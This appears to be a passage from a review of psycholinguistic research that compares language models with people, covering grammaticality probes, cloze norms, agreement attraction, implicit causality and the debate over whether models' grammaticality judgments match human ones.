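To separate this signal from string probability, Li and Kim reversed the usual relationship between the two. They took ungrammatical examples from the most probable 20% of ungrammatical sentences, and grammatical examples from the least probable 20% of grammatical ones. A probe that had only learned to detect probability should then fail on new sentences. Yet average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points for any model, and except in the smallest models, probes that had succeeded before nearly always still succeeded.

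The signal still depended slightly on plausibility. Probes for grammaticality also succeeded on about 11% of the tests of other properties, such as whether an event was plausible or a statement was true, compared with 56% of the tests on grammar. Their accuracy was on average about one point lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. Li and Kim then removed from θ the part it shared with these other properties, which hardly changed the results. When they instead removed the part it shared with other grammatical contrasts, the probes could no longer recognise ungrammatical sentences.

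Wang, Qiu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 with a different method. They made ungrammatical versions of 50,000 newspaper and book sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of six base models. The classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP and two other English collections better than mean log probability did, but was worse at recognising implausible sentences. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the models' log probabilities (.09 to .47).

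The results on Dutch show most clearly how the two measures differ. For Gemma-2-9B, log probability identified the right sentence in 86% of the minimal pairs, and the classifier, trained only on English, did so in 84%. When the same sentences were pooled, the AUC was .63 for log probability and .73 for the classifier. The classifier had an advantage only on the pooled sentences because pairing had removed most of what distorts a probability.

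A poor AUC for string probability is therefore weak evidence that a model does not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, since the distinction may be present inside the model. But even in the five models where this internal signal was strongest, Li and Kim's successful English probes averaged only about 67% accuracy. Their experiments changed the probe and not the model, so they do not show that the model uses this signal when it chooses its next word.

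A probe is practical for free continuations because it can score a sentence without a matching partner. Both studies tested their probes mainly on short sentences from linguistic test collections, not on text written by models. Until someone tests probes on model-written text, a researcher could use one to pick out continuations for a person to check, but should not use it to decide which ones are grammatical.

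## Do models continue sentences the way people do?

People and a model do the same task when they continue the same preambles, so their results are easier to compare than a model's probabilities and a person's rating of a finished sentence. Neither has to give a single right answer, so the comparison is between the distribution of people's continuations and the distribution of the model's.

As with the ambiguous preambles, the human distribution is harder to interpret, because each person normally gives one answer and the researcher pools the answers. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) points out that researchers usually assume everyone draws from the same distribution.

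### Cloze norms and next-word probabilities

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) uses human answers that Peelle and colleagues published in 2020. The collection has 3,085 English preambles, nearly all seven to ten words long, each with at least 100 one-word answers. The models are versions of Pythia with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

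After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the five most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest model's top five tokens were "swarm", "bee", "h", "was" and "colony", where "h" and "was" probably begin "hive" and "wasp". Because many words consist of several tokens, Jacobs and Grobol used only the first token of each human answer. This favours the models, since the first token of a word is always at least as probable as the whole word.

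The best-fitting model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version trained on text without duplicates, had a rank correlation of about .48 between its token probabilities and the cloze probabilities. (A correlation of 1 means both put the answers in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) The model assigned a probability of only about .25 to words that three in four people gave. Its probabilities were closer to people's for words that hardly anyone or nearly everyone gave.

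Some of the gap may come from a difference in the task. People mostly finished the sentence with their one word, but a model's next token doesn't have to end it. For the bees preamble, GPT-2's top five included "black" and "bad", which need a noun after them. To account for this, Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities so that those of the human answers to each preamble added up to one. The most popular answers then received slightly too much probability, if anything, but most of the others still received too little. The probability that the model gave to words nobody answered with therefore explains only part of the mismatch.

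Larger models generally matched people better and depended less on familiar word sequences. The 70-million-parameter model's rankings correlated at .57 with scores based on five-word sequences in Wikipedia, compared with .44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Human answers correlated only weakly with these scores, at .18.

The 2024 study used the same human answers but concluded, more pessimistically, that models' predictions can neither replace human cloze answers nor serve as a model of them. A 160-million-parameter Pythia ranked the most common human answer first only 28% of the time. But the study also found that larger models matched the human answers better and that the rank correlation stayed below .5, so the two papers differ more in emphasis than in results. All of these models are small by present standards, and the figure of .48 may be too low for larger base models. Chat assistants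 could be further from people, given how strongly GPT-4o favoured one option when Jang and colleagues asked it for random choices.

### How much a hundred answers can show

Rare continuations can be missing from human answers, just as they can from a model's samples. A continuation with a 1% probability will be missing from 100 answers about 37% of the time, and one with a 0.1% probability about 90% of the time.

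A count of zero also has no logarithm, so its surprisal is undefined. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, deal with this by smoothing the counts, which gives a little probability to words that nobody produced:

P(w) = (number of people who gave w + 1) / (number of answers + V)

The researcher chooses V, and Nair and Oh used 200 because it worked best for predicting reading times. With V = 200 and 100 answers, a word that nobody gave has a probability of 1/300, or about 0.3%, and a word that 75 people gave drops from 75% to 76/300, or about 25%. Smoothing this strong is unsuitable for directly comparing human and model probabilities, because it would make the model's 25% look like a perfect match.

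In Nair and Oh's study, GPT-2's surprisal predicted how long people look at a word better than cloze data did on four of six measures of reading time. To find out why, they drew as many words from GPT-2 as people had given answers, between about 40 and 90 per preamble, and calculated its probabilities from those counts. GPT-2 then no longer predicted reading times better than the human data. Its advantage had come at least partly from precision, because 90 answers are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, a difference that GPT-2's own probabilities can show.

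It makes sense to collect as many continuations from the model as from people, so that both sets have the same sampling error. Researchers can also split the human answers into two random halves and correlate them, because a model is unlikely to match people much better than people match each other. Sampling error cannot explain a difference as large as 75% against 25%, however, since with 100 answers the margin of error around 75% is only about 8 points.

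The usual cloze task has no time limit, so people can consider several words before they choose, and collecting more answers would not change this. Nair and Oh recommend timed versions, whose answers should be closer to the predictions people make while reading.

### Matching words and matching structures

A poor match in words can hide a perfect match in structure. Suppose that people and a model continue "The teacher gave the" with these words, in invented percentages:

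| Next word | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| student | 50 | 5 |
| children | 10 | 55 |
| book | 35 | 5 |
| homework | 5 | 35 |

The two distributions overlap by only 25%, which is the sum of the smaller figure in each row. But if we compare only which comes first, the recipient or the thing given, the model matches people exactly. Both name the recipient first 60% of the time and the thing given first 40%.

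Speakers can also begin with the same word but produce different structures. Two speakers may both write "book", after which one adds "to the student" and the other adds "a quick look", making the second sentence a double-object dative. A one-word answer cannot show this difference, so comparing structures requires whole continuations.

The cloze norms mainly test vocabulary and world knowledge. The five common human answers about bees are all singular nouns, as are the model's "swarm", "bee" and "colony". A correlation of .48 on such preambles is weak evidence about whether people and models use the same constructions.

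To compare structures, the researcher sorts both sets of continuations by the same rules and compares the share of the target construction for each preamble, because an average over all preambles can hide differences. Suppose people use a double-object dative in 80% of their continuations of one preamble and 20% of another, while a model uses it in 50% of both. The averages are identical, but the model is off by 30 points on each preamble. Reporting the average absolute difference as well would reveal this, though chance keeps that figure above zero even when the model matches people. With 100 continuations each from people and the model, and a true share of 50% for both, it would be about 6 points.

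### Construction rates in longer texts

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) analysed the 500-word continuations mentioned earlier, in which chat assistants overused participial clauses. They took 12,000 texts, from fiction and academic articles to podcast transcripts, and compared six models' continuations with what the human author had written next. They counted 66 linguistic features and compared them text by text, so differences in genre and topic largely cancelled out.

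GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. It used "that" clauses as subjects ("That he left surprised her") 2.6 times as often, and nominalisations, such as "development" for "develop", 2.1 times as often. It used passives without a "by" phrase about half as often as people did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models showed mostly the same patterns as the 8-billion-parameter ones.

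The models and the human authors did not have quite the same task, because the models were instructed to imitate a style while the authors were continuing texts they had planned. About 31% of the texts were excluded because at least one model refused or wrote too little.

More recent work finds some of the same patterns. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), nearly all the models used participial clauses and nominalisations more often than people in every kind of text, except for the Qwen models when they wrote stories. Other differences appeared in only one kind of text, so a rate measured on news articles may not hold for conversation.

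*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) also reports differences between models and journalists, for example in how often they combined a word with its complement. None remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. But with only nine datasets, the test could have missed real differences, so this is weak evidence that models and journalists use constructions equally often.

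All three studies examine long passages, and Reinhart and colleagues had only one human continuation of each opening. The studies can show that a model overuses a construction overall, but not how people's choices vary after a particular preamble. Measuring that variation requires many people to complete the same sentence, as in the cloze norms, but with room for more than one word.

### Continuations after "because"

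People's completions also depend on what they know about events. People tend to continue "Gary scared Anna because" by writing about Gary, but "Gary feared Anna because" by writing about Anna. Linguists call this bias implicit causality. "He was violent" and "she was violent" are equally grammatical after either opening, so the choice between them doesn't test knowledge of syntax.

*John praised Mary because he?* (2021) describes how Ferstl and colleagues measured the bias in 2011. They had 96 people complete such sentences with 305 verbs and gave each verb a score:

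bias = 100 × (continuations about the subject − continuations about the object) / (sum of both)

*Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2023) compares GPT-2's probabilities for "he" and "she" with bias scores from human continuations. A verb with 80 continuations about the subject and 20 about the object scores 60. For the verbs most strongly biased towards the object, the model's preferred pronoun matched the human bias 80% of the time. For verbs biased towards the subject, it matched much more often when the subject was male, which suggests a general preference for "he".

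People then rated 1,000 of GPT-2's full continuations on how reasonable they were as explanations, and only 32% averaged at least 4 out of 5. One that fell below 4 was "The mother scared the father because he was a little too big for her." The sentence is well formed, but the reason makes no sense. Huynh and colleagues had removed repetitions before collecting the ratings, so clumsy wording was not the main problem.

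When Cai and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Vicuna in 2023, both models showed the bias in the same direction as people. Results are less consistent when models are given written instructions. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Qwen's continuations did not show the bias with any of four prompts. So when a model continues a sentence differently from people, researchers have to check whether the continuation differs in its grammar or in the event it describes.

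### Agreement errors in people

People's continuations are not always grammatical. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) played recorded preambles such as "The key to the cabinets" to 40 students, who repeated each one as fast as they could and added an ending of their choice. In 63 of the 1,280 responses, the verb disagreed with its subject.

Of these errors, 50 came after a singular subject and a plural noun closer to the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets are". That is about 16% of the 320 responses to preambles of this type. When both nouns were singular, there were only two errors in 320 responses. Psycholinguists call this effect agreement attraction, and they call the interfering noun, here "cabinets", the attractor.

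The students were not simply treating the nearest noun as the subject. If they had been, "The keys to the cabinet is" should have been as common as "The key to the cabinets are", but preambles of that type led to only seven errors. Adding adjectives, as in "The key to the ornate Victorian cabinets", made no difference, with 25 errors after short preambles and 25 after long ones. Nor did it matter whether the singular noun stood for several objects. "The label on the bottles" implies many labels and "The key to the cabinets" only one key, but the two types produced 19 and 18 errors.

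A further 241 responses contained a verb that has the same form in the singular and the plural, such as most past-tense verbs, and so could not show agreement. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, avoided this loss by asking 384 people to choose between "is" and "are". They compared the answers with those of LSTMs they had trained specifically to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural.

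Both people and networks made most of their errors after a singular subject with a plural attractor. After preambles like "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", people chose the wrong verb about 23% of the time. The networks' worst error rates were similar, at 24% for the larger networks and 30% for the smaller ones. A researcher who tested only preambles like this might conclude that the networks process agreement much as people do.

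Other preambles showed that models do not continue sentences the way people do. When the attractor was in a prepositional phrase, as in "The demo tape from the popular rock singers", people made slightly more errors, but the networks made far fewer. When there was no attractor, people were still wrong about 7% of the time, probably through inattention. The networks made no errors in that case after Linzen and Leonard excluded five preambles, most of which contained rare words.

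The networks seemed to rely on relative clauses being short. After "The lion that the tigers ate", the next verb should be singular. The networks made fewer errors on that verb when the clause was longer, as in "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate", but more errors on the verb inside the clause, as if the clause had already ended.

### Attraction in transformers

von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested whether newer models show the same effect. They used 11 base models with up to 4 billion parameters and measured the surprisal of a given verb. The human data were reading times, so neither side produced any continuations. People read "were" faster in "The slogan on the posters were" than in "The slogan on the poster were", although both are ungrammatical.

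All 11 models showed this effect. On average, the plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits. Nine models also showed an effect of the attractor in ungrammatical sentences with plural subjects, though the readers had not. That may not count against the models, since two earlier studies of speech had found an effect in such sentences.

The models were much less human-like on relative clauses. In "The marines who the officer want to promote", the attractor "marines" comes before the subject, "officer". No model reproduced the full human pattern, and results differed between models. Larger models matched people no better, and the two Gemma-3 models, one of them the largest in the study, were among the least human-like.

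The surprisals give a rough estimate of how often the models would produce an error. After a preamble with a plural attractor, the correct verb had an average surprisal of about 5.4 bits and the wrong one about 10.4. A gap of 5 bits means odds of about 31 to 1 in favor of the correct verb, so a model choosing only between these two verbs would pick the wrong one about 3% of the time. Without the attractor, the gap is about 7.2 bits and the error rate about 0.7%. By this estimate, attraction makes errors nearly five times as common in the models, compared with 25 times in Bock and Miller's experiment. The models' error rate with an attractor is also well below the students' 16%. The comparison is only approximate because the sentences were different, the students were speaking under time pressure, and the average surprisals don't show that the risk of error is much higher after some preambles.

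### Is a model without errors a better model?

A model that always writes "is" after "The key to the cabinets" follows the agreement rule more reliably than people do. In a test of whether the model has learned agreement, this counts in its favour, provided it also inflects unlikely verbs correctly. Linguists don't conclude from the students' slips that the students hadn't learned agreement, and there is no reason to require a model to make the same slips.

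A model that makes no errors is inadequate for explaining how people produce sentences, because it predicts none of the 50 errors that attraction caused. A model that chose the wrong verb 16% of the time after every preamble would be no better. A good model of people has to make errors more often with plural attractors than with singular ones, and adding adjectives should not make its errors more frequent.

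The error rate also depends on decoding. The 3% estimate assumes a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of 31 to 1, to about 960 to 1, and cuts the error rate to 0.1%. Greedy decoding would remove the error.

Models may make the same agreement errors as people for a different reason. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) followed small Pythia models through training, with ten versions of each size. At first the models gave the more frequent verb form, such as "is" rather than "are", a higher probability whatever the subject was. Then they became sensitive to the noun just before the verb, and strong attraction effects appeared. After that, accuracy rose for all types of sentence. At the middle stage, a model makes attraction errors because it relies on the preceding word. Bock and Miller's results rule out that explanation for people,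 since the students rarely made the error with a singular attractor.

Models may also have learned the errors from people, whose slips appear in the training text. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise this possibility and suggest it could explain why models from the same family resembled one another. Retraining a model without sentences like "The key to the cabinets are" would test this. If attraction disappeared, that would mean the model had been copying human errors, and we could learn little from its resemblance to people about how either computes agreement.

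## Do continuation results agree with human grammaticality judgments?

The students who said "The key to the cabinets are" would probably have rejected the phrase if they had read it afterwards. People also accept sentences they would never say, such as "My aunt's third-best trombone has never been to Portugal." What people say depends on what they want to express and how much time they have to plan it, while someone judging a sentence doesn't have to produce it and can read it twice. Since people's own sentences don't perfectly match their judgments, we shouldn't expect a model's continuations to match them perfectly either.

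Models can show a similar gap. According to *Explain-then-Process*, chat models that write fluently often do poorly when they are asked which sentence of a minimal pair is acceptable. They typically begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentences, which often obscures the feature being tested.

### Asking models for a verdict

Much of the dispute about models and human judgments goes back to one set of 80 sentences. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and an early ChatGPT whether each sentence was grammatically correct in English. The sentences covered eight phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each, and each model judged every sentence ten times. Four of the phenomena were agreement with an attractor, the order of adjectives, the order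 of adverbs, and superfluous pronouns in relative clauses. These are examples of the other four, two of them shortened:

| Phenomenon | Sentence labelled ungrammatical | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphora | The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves | "themselves" does not match "foreman" |
| Centre embedding | The shirt that the seamstress who the officer had investigated needed to be dry cleaned | "the seamstress" has no verb |
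| Comparatives | Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did | a number of couples cannot be compared with one person |
| Negative polarity | The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism for a bad trial | "no" is inside the relative clause, so it cannot license "ever" |

The models were right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". Since half the sentences were grammatical, these figures imply that the models said yes to about 82% of the grammatical sentences and 68% of the ungrammatical ones. They did better than chance on ungrammatical sentences only when the phenomenon was agreement.

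Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate a bias towards "yes" from the ability to tell sentences apart:

d′ = z(share of "yes" for grammatical sentences) − z(share of "yes" for ungrammatical sentences)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, and a d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Dentella and colleagues found a d′ of about 0.63. An unbiased judge with this sensitivity would still be right only about 62% of the time, so the bias accounts for only a small part of the poor result.

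The models also changed their answer about 22% of the time when they judged the same sentence again. Dentella and colleagues argue that models should be at least as stable as people, because models don't get tired or distracted. But the models ran at their default settings, and random sampling alone could produce this much instability. If a model gives one answer with 87% probability, two independent draws will differ about 23% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13).

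The 80 people in the comparison group were much more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences, gave more stable answers and improved with repetition. However, each person completed a hundred trials on only one phenomenon, while the models received all eight mixed together. This gave people more chance to notice what the test was about.

### The same sentences as minimal pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They measured probabilities directly, as Hu and Levy had recommended. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, then checked whether the models gave the grammatical version a higher probability.

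Accuracy was at or near 100% on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, where people had also done badly, with 47.1% correct. People complete such sentences correctly only about half the time, so both their production and their judgments are poor for this construction.

Hu and colleagues also compared the surprisal of each original sentence, minus that of its partner, with the share of people who had accepted it. The correlation was −.74 for text-davinci-002 and −.67 for text-davinci-003, so people were less likely to accept sentences that were more surprising than their partners. These correlations are strong partly because of the design. Half of the sentences were grammatical, and grammaticality both raises the acceptance rate and lowers the surprisal difference. A model that always preferred the grammatical version could therefore correlate well with people without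 matching any finer differences in their judgments. Calculating the correlation separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would show whether the model matches those finer differences.

Their objection to the labels is convincing. On the anaphora sentences, one group of participants followed the labels and another accepted everything, probably because many English speakers use "themselves" for one person. Participants also judged adverb sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" grammatical 43% of the time, although Dentella and colleagues had labelled them ungrammatical. When people disagree this much, accuracy against a single label measures dialect as well as grammatical knowledge.

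The models had also answered freely, whereas people had pressed one letter key for "correct" and another for "not correct". Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions, including the two letters. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still scored close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, even when scored against the original labels.

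### Judging one sentence at a time

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another, so models should have to do the same. They reasoned that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, some surprisal threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best possible threshold classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same accuracy as when the models answered questions.

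Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) extended their analysis in a longer article, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. They looked for thresholds in the scores that Hu and Frank collected from 13 models. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 61% across these sentences and BLiMP.

Choosing between two sentences is normally easier than judging one, but this explains little of the rise from about 60% accuracy on single sentences to nearly 100% on matched pairs. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a judge who is right about 60% of single sentences would choose correctly between two unrelated sentences about 64% of the time. Most of the rise must therefore come from matching the sentences. A model can get every matched pair right and still fail the threshold test, as the theory of string probability predicts.

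Leivada and colleagues also argue that models differ from people in needing a comparison. But the researcher, not the model, needs the partner sentence, to interpret a number that was never an answer to the question "Is this grammatical?" The probes in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* find a signal in single sentences, and it is not limited to one rule. When Li and Kim built each probe from one grammatical phenomenon and tested it only on others, the success rate fell by just 2.2 percentage points on average. Still, a successful probe doesn't mean that the model can give the judgment itself.

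The reply makes a stronger case when it questions the claim that the models are "human-like". Hu and colleagues compared models' preferences within sentence pairs with people's judgments of single sentences. They did not ask people to choose between the sentences in each pair, so there are no human scores on the same task to compare with the models' near-perfect ones.

The two teams also disagreed about how to code the models' answers. When one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu and colleagues counted the final letter as the answer "correct". Leivada and colleagues recoded such replies as errors and found that people were more accurate than both davinci models. This changes little, since Hu and colleagues had already reported that those two models scored near chance. Leivada and colleagues accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 performed better, but point out that the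 test sentences were online by then, so the models may have seen them in training.

### Odd sentences and ungrammatical ones

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) continued the dispute with a new set of sentences in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They started from 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways. "Cold beer" was less frequent but normal, "water cold" was ungrammatical, "cold tears" was strange but possible, and "cold laptops" made no sense as a drink.

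In eight models with up to 32 billion parameters, ungrammatical, nonsensical, and strange but possible endings all raised surprisal much more than the less frequent ending did. But nonsensical endings raised it significantly more than ungrammatical ones in every model, by 2.3 to 4.7 bits on average. Strange but possible endings raised it about as much as ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth.

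These results are further evidence against inferring grammaticality from surprisal, but not against using minimal pairs. "Cold water" and "cold laptops" describe different situations, so a model with perfect grammar should still assign one a much lower probability than the other. The ungrammatical endings may also be a weak test. "A glass of water cold" could continue with "enough to hurt his teeth", so it is an error only if the sentence stops there.

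Leivada and colleagues note that supporters of string probability have since softened their claim and now say that the probability of the message can outweigh the effect of grammar. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that raw surprisal reflects other things besides grammar, but they disagree about whether a comparison that controls for those things reveals grammatical knowledge.

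Researchers also disagree about whether people should be allowed to reread the material during a test. Leivada and colleagues describe a 2025 replication of one of the group's language tests, in which Goldberg and colleagues prevented rereading. People's accuracy fell, and the gap between them and the models closed. Leivada and colleagues consider this unfair to people because models have no comparable memory limit. Allowing rereading is better for measuring people's grammatical knowledge, while preventing it is better for measuring how they process a sentence as they hear it.

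### Judgments by newer models

GPT-4 narrowed the original gap considerably. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested it on the four phenomena in the table above, and it scored 80%, compared with 76% for people. It was right on 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies about 66% on the ungrammatical ones, and its answers were slightly less stable than people's. Dentella and colleagues conclude that it is still not sensitive to ungrammaticality in the way people are. The anaphora sentences complicate this conclusion because accepting singular "themselves" counts as an error, although many English speakers accept it.

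Current models agree with people much more often, but high agreement can be misleading. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) compared Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna with human judges on 348 BLiMP pairs. About 20 people chose the more natural sentence in each pair. Given the same task, the models agreed with the majority of people on 94% to 95% of the pairs, compared with 87% for a single person and 93% for a panel of five.

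In 19 of the pairs, or 5.5%, no more than half of the people chose the sentence that BLiMP labels as acceptable. A judge who always followed the labels would agree with people on about 94.5% of all pairs and miss all 19 exceptions. The models came close to this, detecting only 9% to 20% of the exceptions, while a single person detected 47%. For example, people were evenly divided between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", but every model chose the first, which is the labelled answer. With only 19 exceptions, these percentages are rough. BLiMP has been public since 2020, so the models may also have learned some of its labels.

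In Quebec French, 12 people had judged each of 1,693 pairs. The models detected 38% to 46% of the exceptions, compared with 50% for a single person. The models agreed with the majority 90% to 92% of the time, slightly less than in English.

The models agreed less with people when the models rated each sentence separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement fell to between 81% and 90% in English and between 74% and 79% in French. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which treated equal ratings for the two sentences as a rejection of the label. The human judges also had a different task, because they saw both sentences together.

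Tang and Qu then measured the string probabilities that ten smaller open models gave to the same pairs. They looked only at pairs where most people agreed with the label. The open models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on pairs where Gemini's ratings contradicted the label than on the others. The gap was 13.7 points for pairs where a single person's ratings contradicted it. Gemini's explicit judgments and the smaller models' probabilities thus tend to be wrong on the same sentences, including many that people find easy. A chat assistant used to judge another model's continuations may therefore make the same mistakes as that model.

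### Asking people to rate continuations

The most direct way to compare continuations with human judgments is to have people judge the sentences a model writes. This method requires no assumption about how probability relates to grammaticality, and it doesn't require the model to understand a question about grammar.

Qian and Levy (2022), in *Flexible Generation from Fragmentary Linguistic Input*, compared people with three models trained to fill gaps and with their own system, GibbsComplete, which combines two existing models without further training. They used a harder version of the continuation task, in which text could be missing before, between and after the given words. For example, "___ published won ___" can become "The book they just published won a prestigious award".

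GibbsComplete first predicts how many tokens are missing from each gap. BERT then replaces one token at a time over 500 steps. The system produces 1,000 candidates this way, ranks them by their average log probability under GPT-2, and keeps the best. All the models in the study are old, but Qian and Levy's three ways of evaluating the completions are still useful.

Human raters scored completions of 30 fragments from 1 to 100 for grammaticality, coherence, interest and overall quality, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. GibbsComplete and two of the other models received similar scores for grammaticality. Their sentences sounded fluent but were not always coherent, which a single quality score would not have shown.

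To test grammar more strictly, Qian and Levy designed 26 types of fragment that force a particular structure. In "The paintings that the artist gave to ___ is ___", the plural "paintings" cannot be the subject of "is", so the writer has to find another subject. A parser checked 35 completions of each fragment for the required structure. People did significantly better than all the models except two of those fine-tuned to fill gaps, and neither of those two scored higher than people.

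GibbsComplete had an advantage because it could pick the best of many candidates. When Qian and Levy ranked the other models' completions the same way, the two strongest models matched people. This control is important in any study of rated continuations because choosing the best of a thousand sentences tests a different ability from writing one.

The third evaluation used fragments with no single correct structure, such as "___ museum ___ city ___". In "The museum gives the city a sense of style", the smallest phrase that contains both words is the whole sentence. In "The museum closest to the city center is offering free admissions", it is a noun phrase. Qian and Levy sorted these phrases into five categories and measured how far each model's proportions were from people's:

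mean squared error = (1/5) × Σ (model's share − people's share)², summed over the five categories

GibbsComplete had the lowest error overall, significantly lower than two of the three fine-tuned models. People had rated the completions from one of those two about as grammatical as GibbsComplete's, so completions can sound equally grammatical without having the structures that people would choose. Part of every error is noise, because with 18 people and 35 model completions per fragment, samples from two identical distributions would still differ by about 0.01 on this measure.

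The fluency confound also affects ratings of continuations, since a model that avoids difficult constructions may receive excellent ratings. The fragments that force a structure partly solve this problem, so it helps to report both results.

### Designing a fair comparison

Ideally, people and the model would complete the same preambles, and a second group of people would rate all the sentences without knowing who wrote them. The raters and the model would also judge sentences prepared by the researcher, some of them ungrammatical. The researcher would then have production and judgment data for both people and the model, and could use the gap between the two in people as a standard for the gap in the model.

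*Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) compares human grammaticality judgments with ChatGPT's judgments, not its continuations. ChatGPT judged 2,355 sentences from an earlier study of 936 people, covering 148 contrasts from *Linguistic Inquiry*. It did the same three tasks as those people: scoring sentences relative to a reference sentence, rating them on a seven-point scale and choosing between the members of pairs. Depending on the task and the statistical test, ChatGPT agreed with linguists on 73% to 95% of the contrasts, with an overall estimate of 89%. The people in the earlier study had agreed with linguists on 95%.

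For the first task, Qiu and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from February 2023, the same month in which Dentella and colleagues found an accuracy of 57%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Qiu and colleagues used different sentences and averaged over several sentences and many runs before deciding whether ChatGPT agreed on a contrast. But a difference this large shows that readers can learn little about a model's grammatical judgment from a single percentage without the details of the task.

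People should rate sentences on a graded scale, because their judgments are graded. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a 2017 study by Lau and colleagues, who introduced errors into English sentences by translating them into another language and back. People's ratings of the results were spread along a range, like their ratings of body weight, rather than split into two groups, like their judgments of odd and even numbers. Even if a sentence either breaks a rule of the grammar or doesn't, as Leivada and colleagues maintain, a yes-or-no question would discard information about how people respond.

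People and the model also need to see each sentence in the same context. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020) found in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* that putting text before a sentence pushes people's ratings closer together, and that relevant text also raises them. If people see a sentence alone but the model sees it after a paragraph, their scores may differ because of the paragraph.

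As with cloze answers, human disagreement limits how well any model can match the ratings. If r is the correlation between the average scores of two random halves of the raters, the reliability of the full group's average and the highest correlation we can expect from a perfect predictor are:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

ceiling ≈ √reliability

For the BLiMP pairs that Tang and Qu used, r was .537. This gives a reliability of about .70 and a ceiling of about .84, so a model that correlated at .80 with these judgments would be close to the ceiling. Averages also hide groups of speakers with different grammars, as with singular "themselves", so researchers should check whether the ratings of a sentence form two clusters before treating the average as a target.

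Raters should score grammaticality and plausibility separately, and the prepared sentences should vary the two independently. The sentences about John's drink could come in four versions, ending in "cold water", "water cold", "cold laptops" and "laptops cold". A score that tracks grammar should fall by a similar amount whether "cold water" or "cold laptops" is reversed. If it falls mainly when "laptops" replaces "water", it is measuring plausibility.
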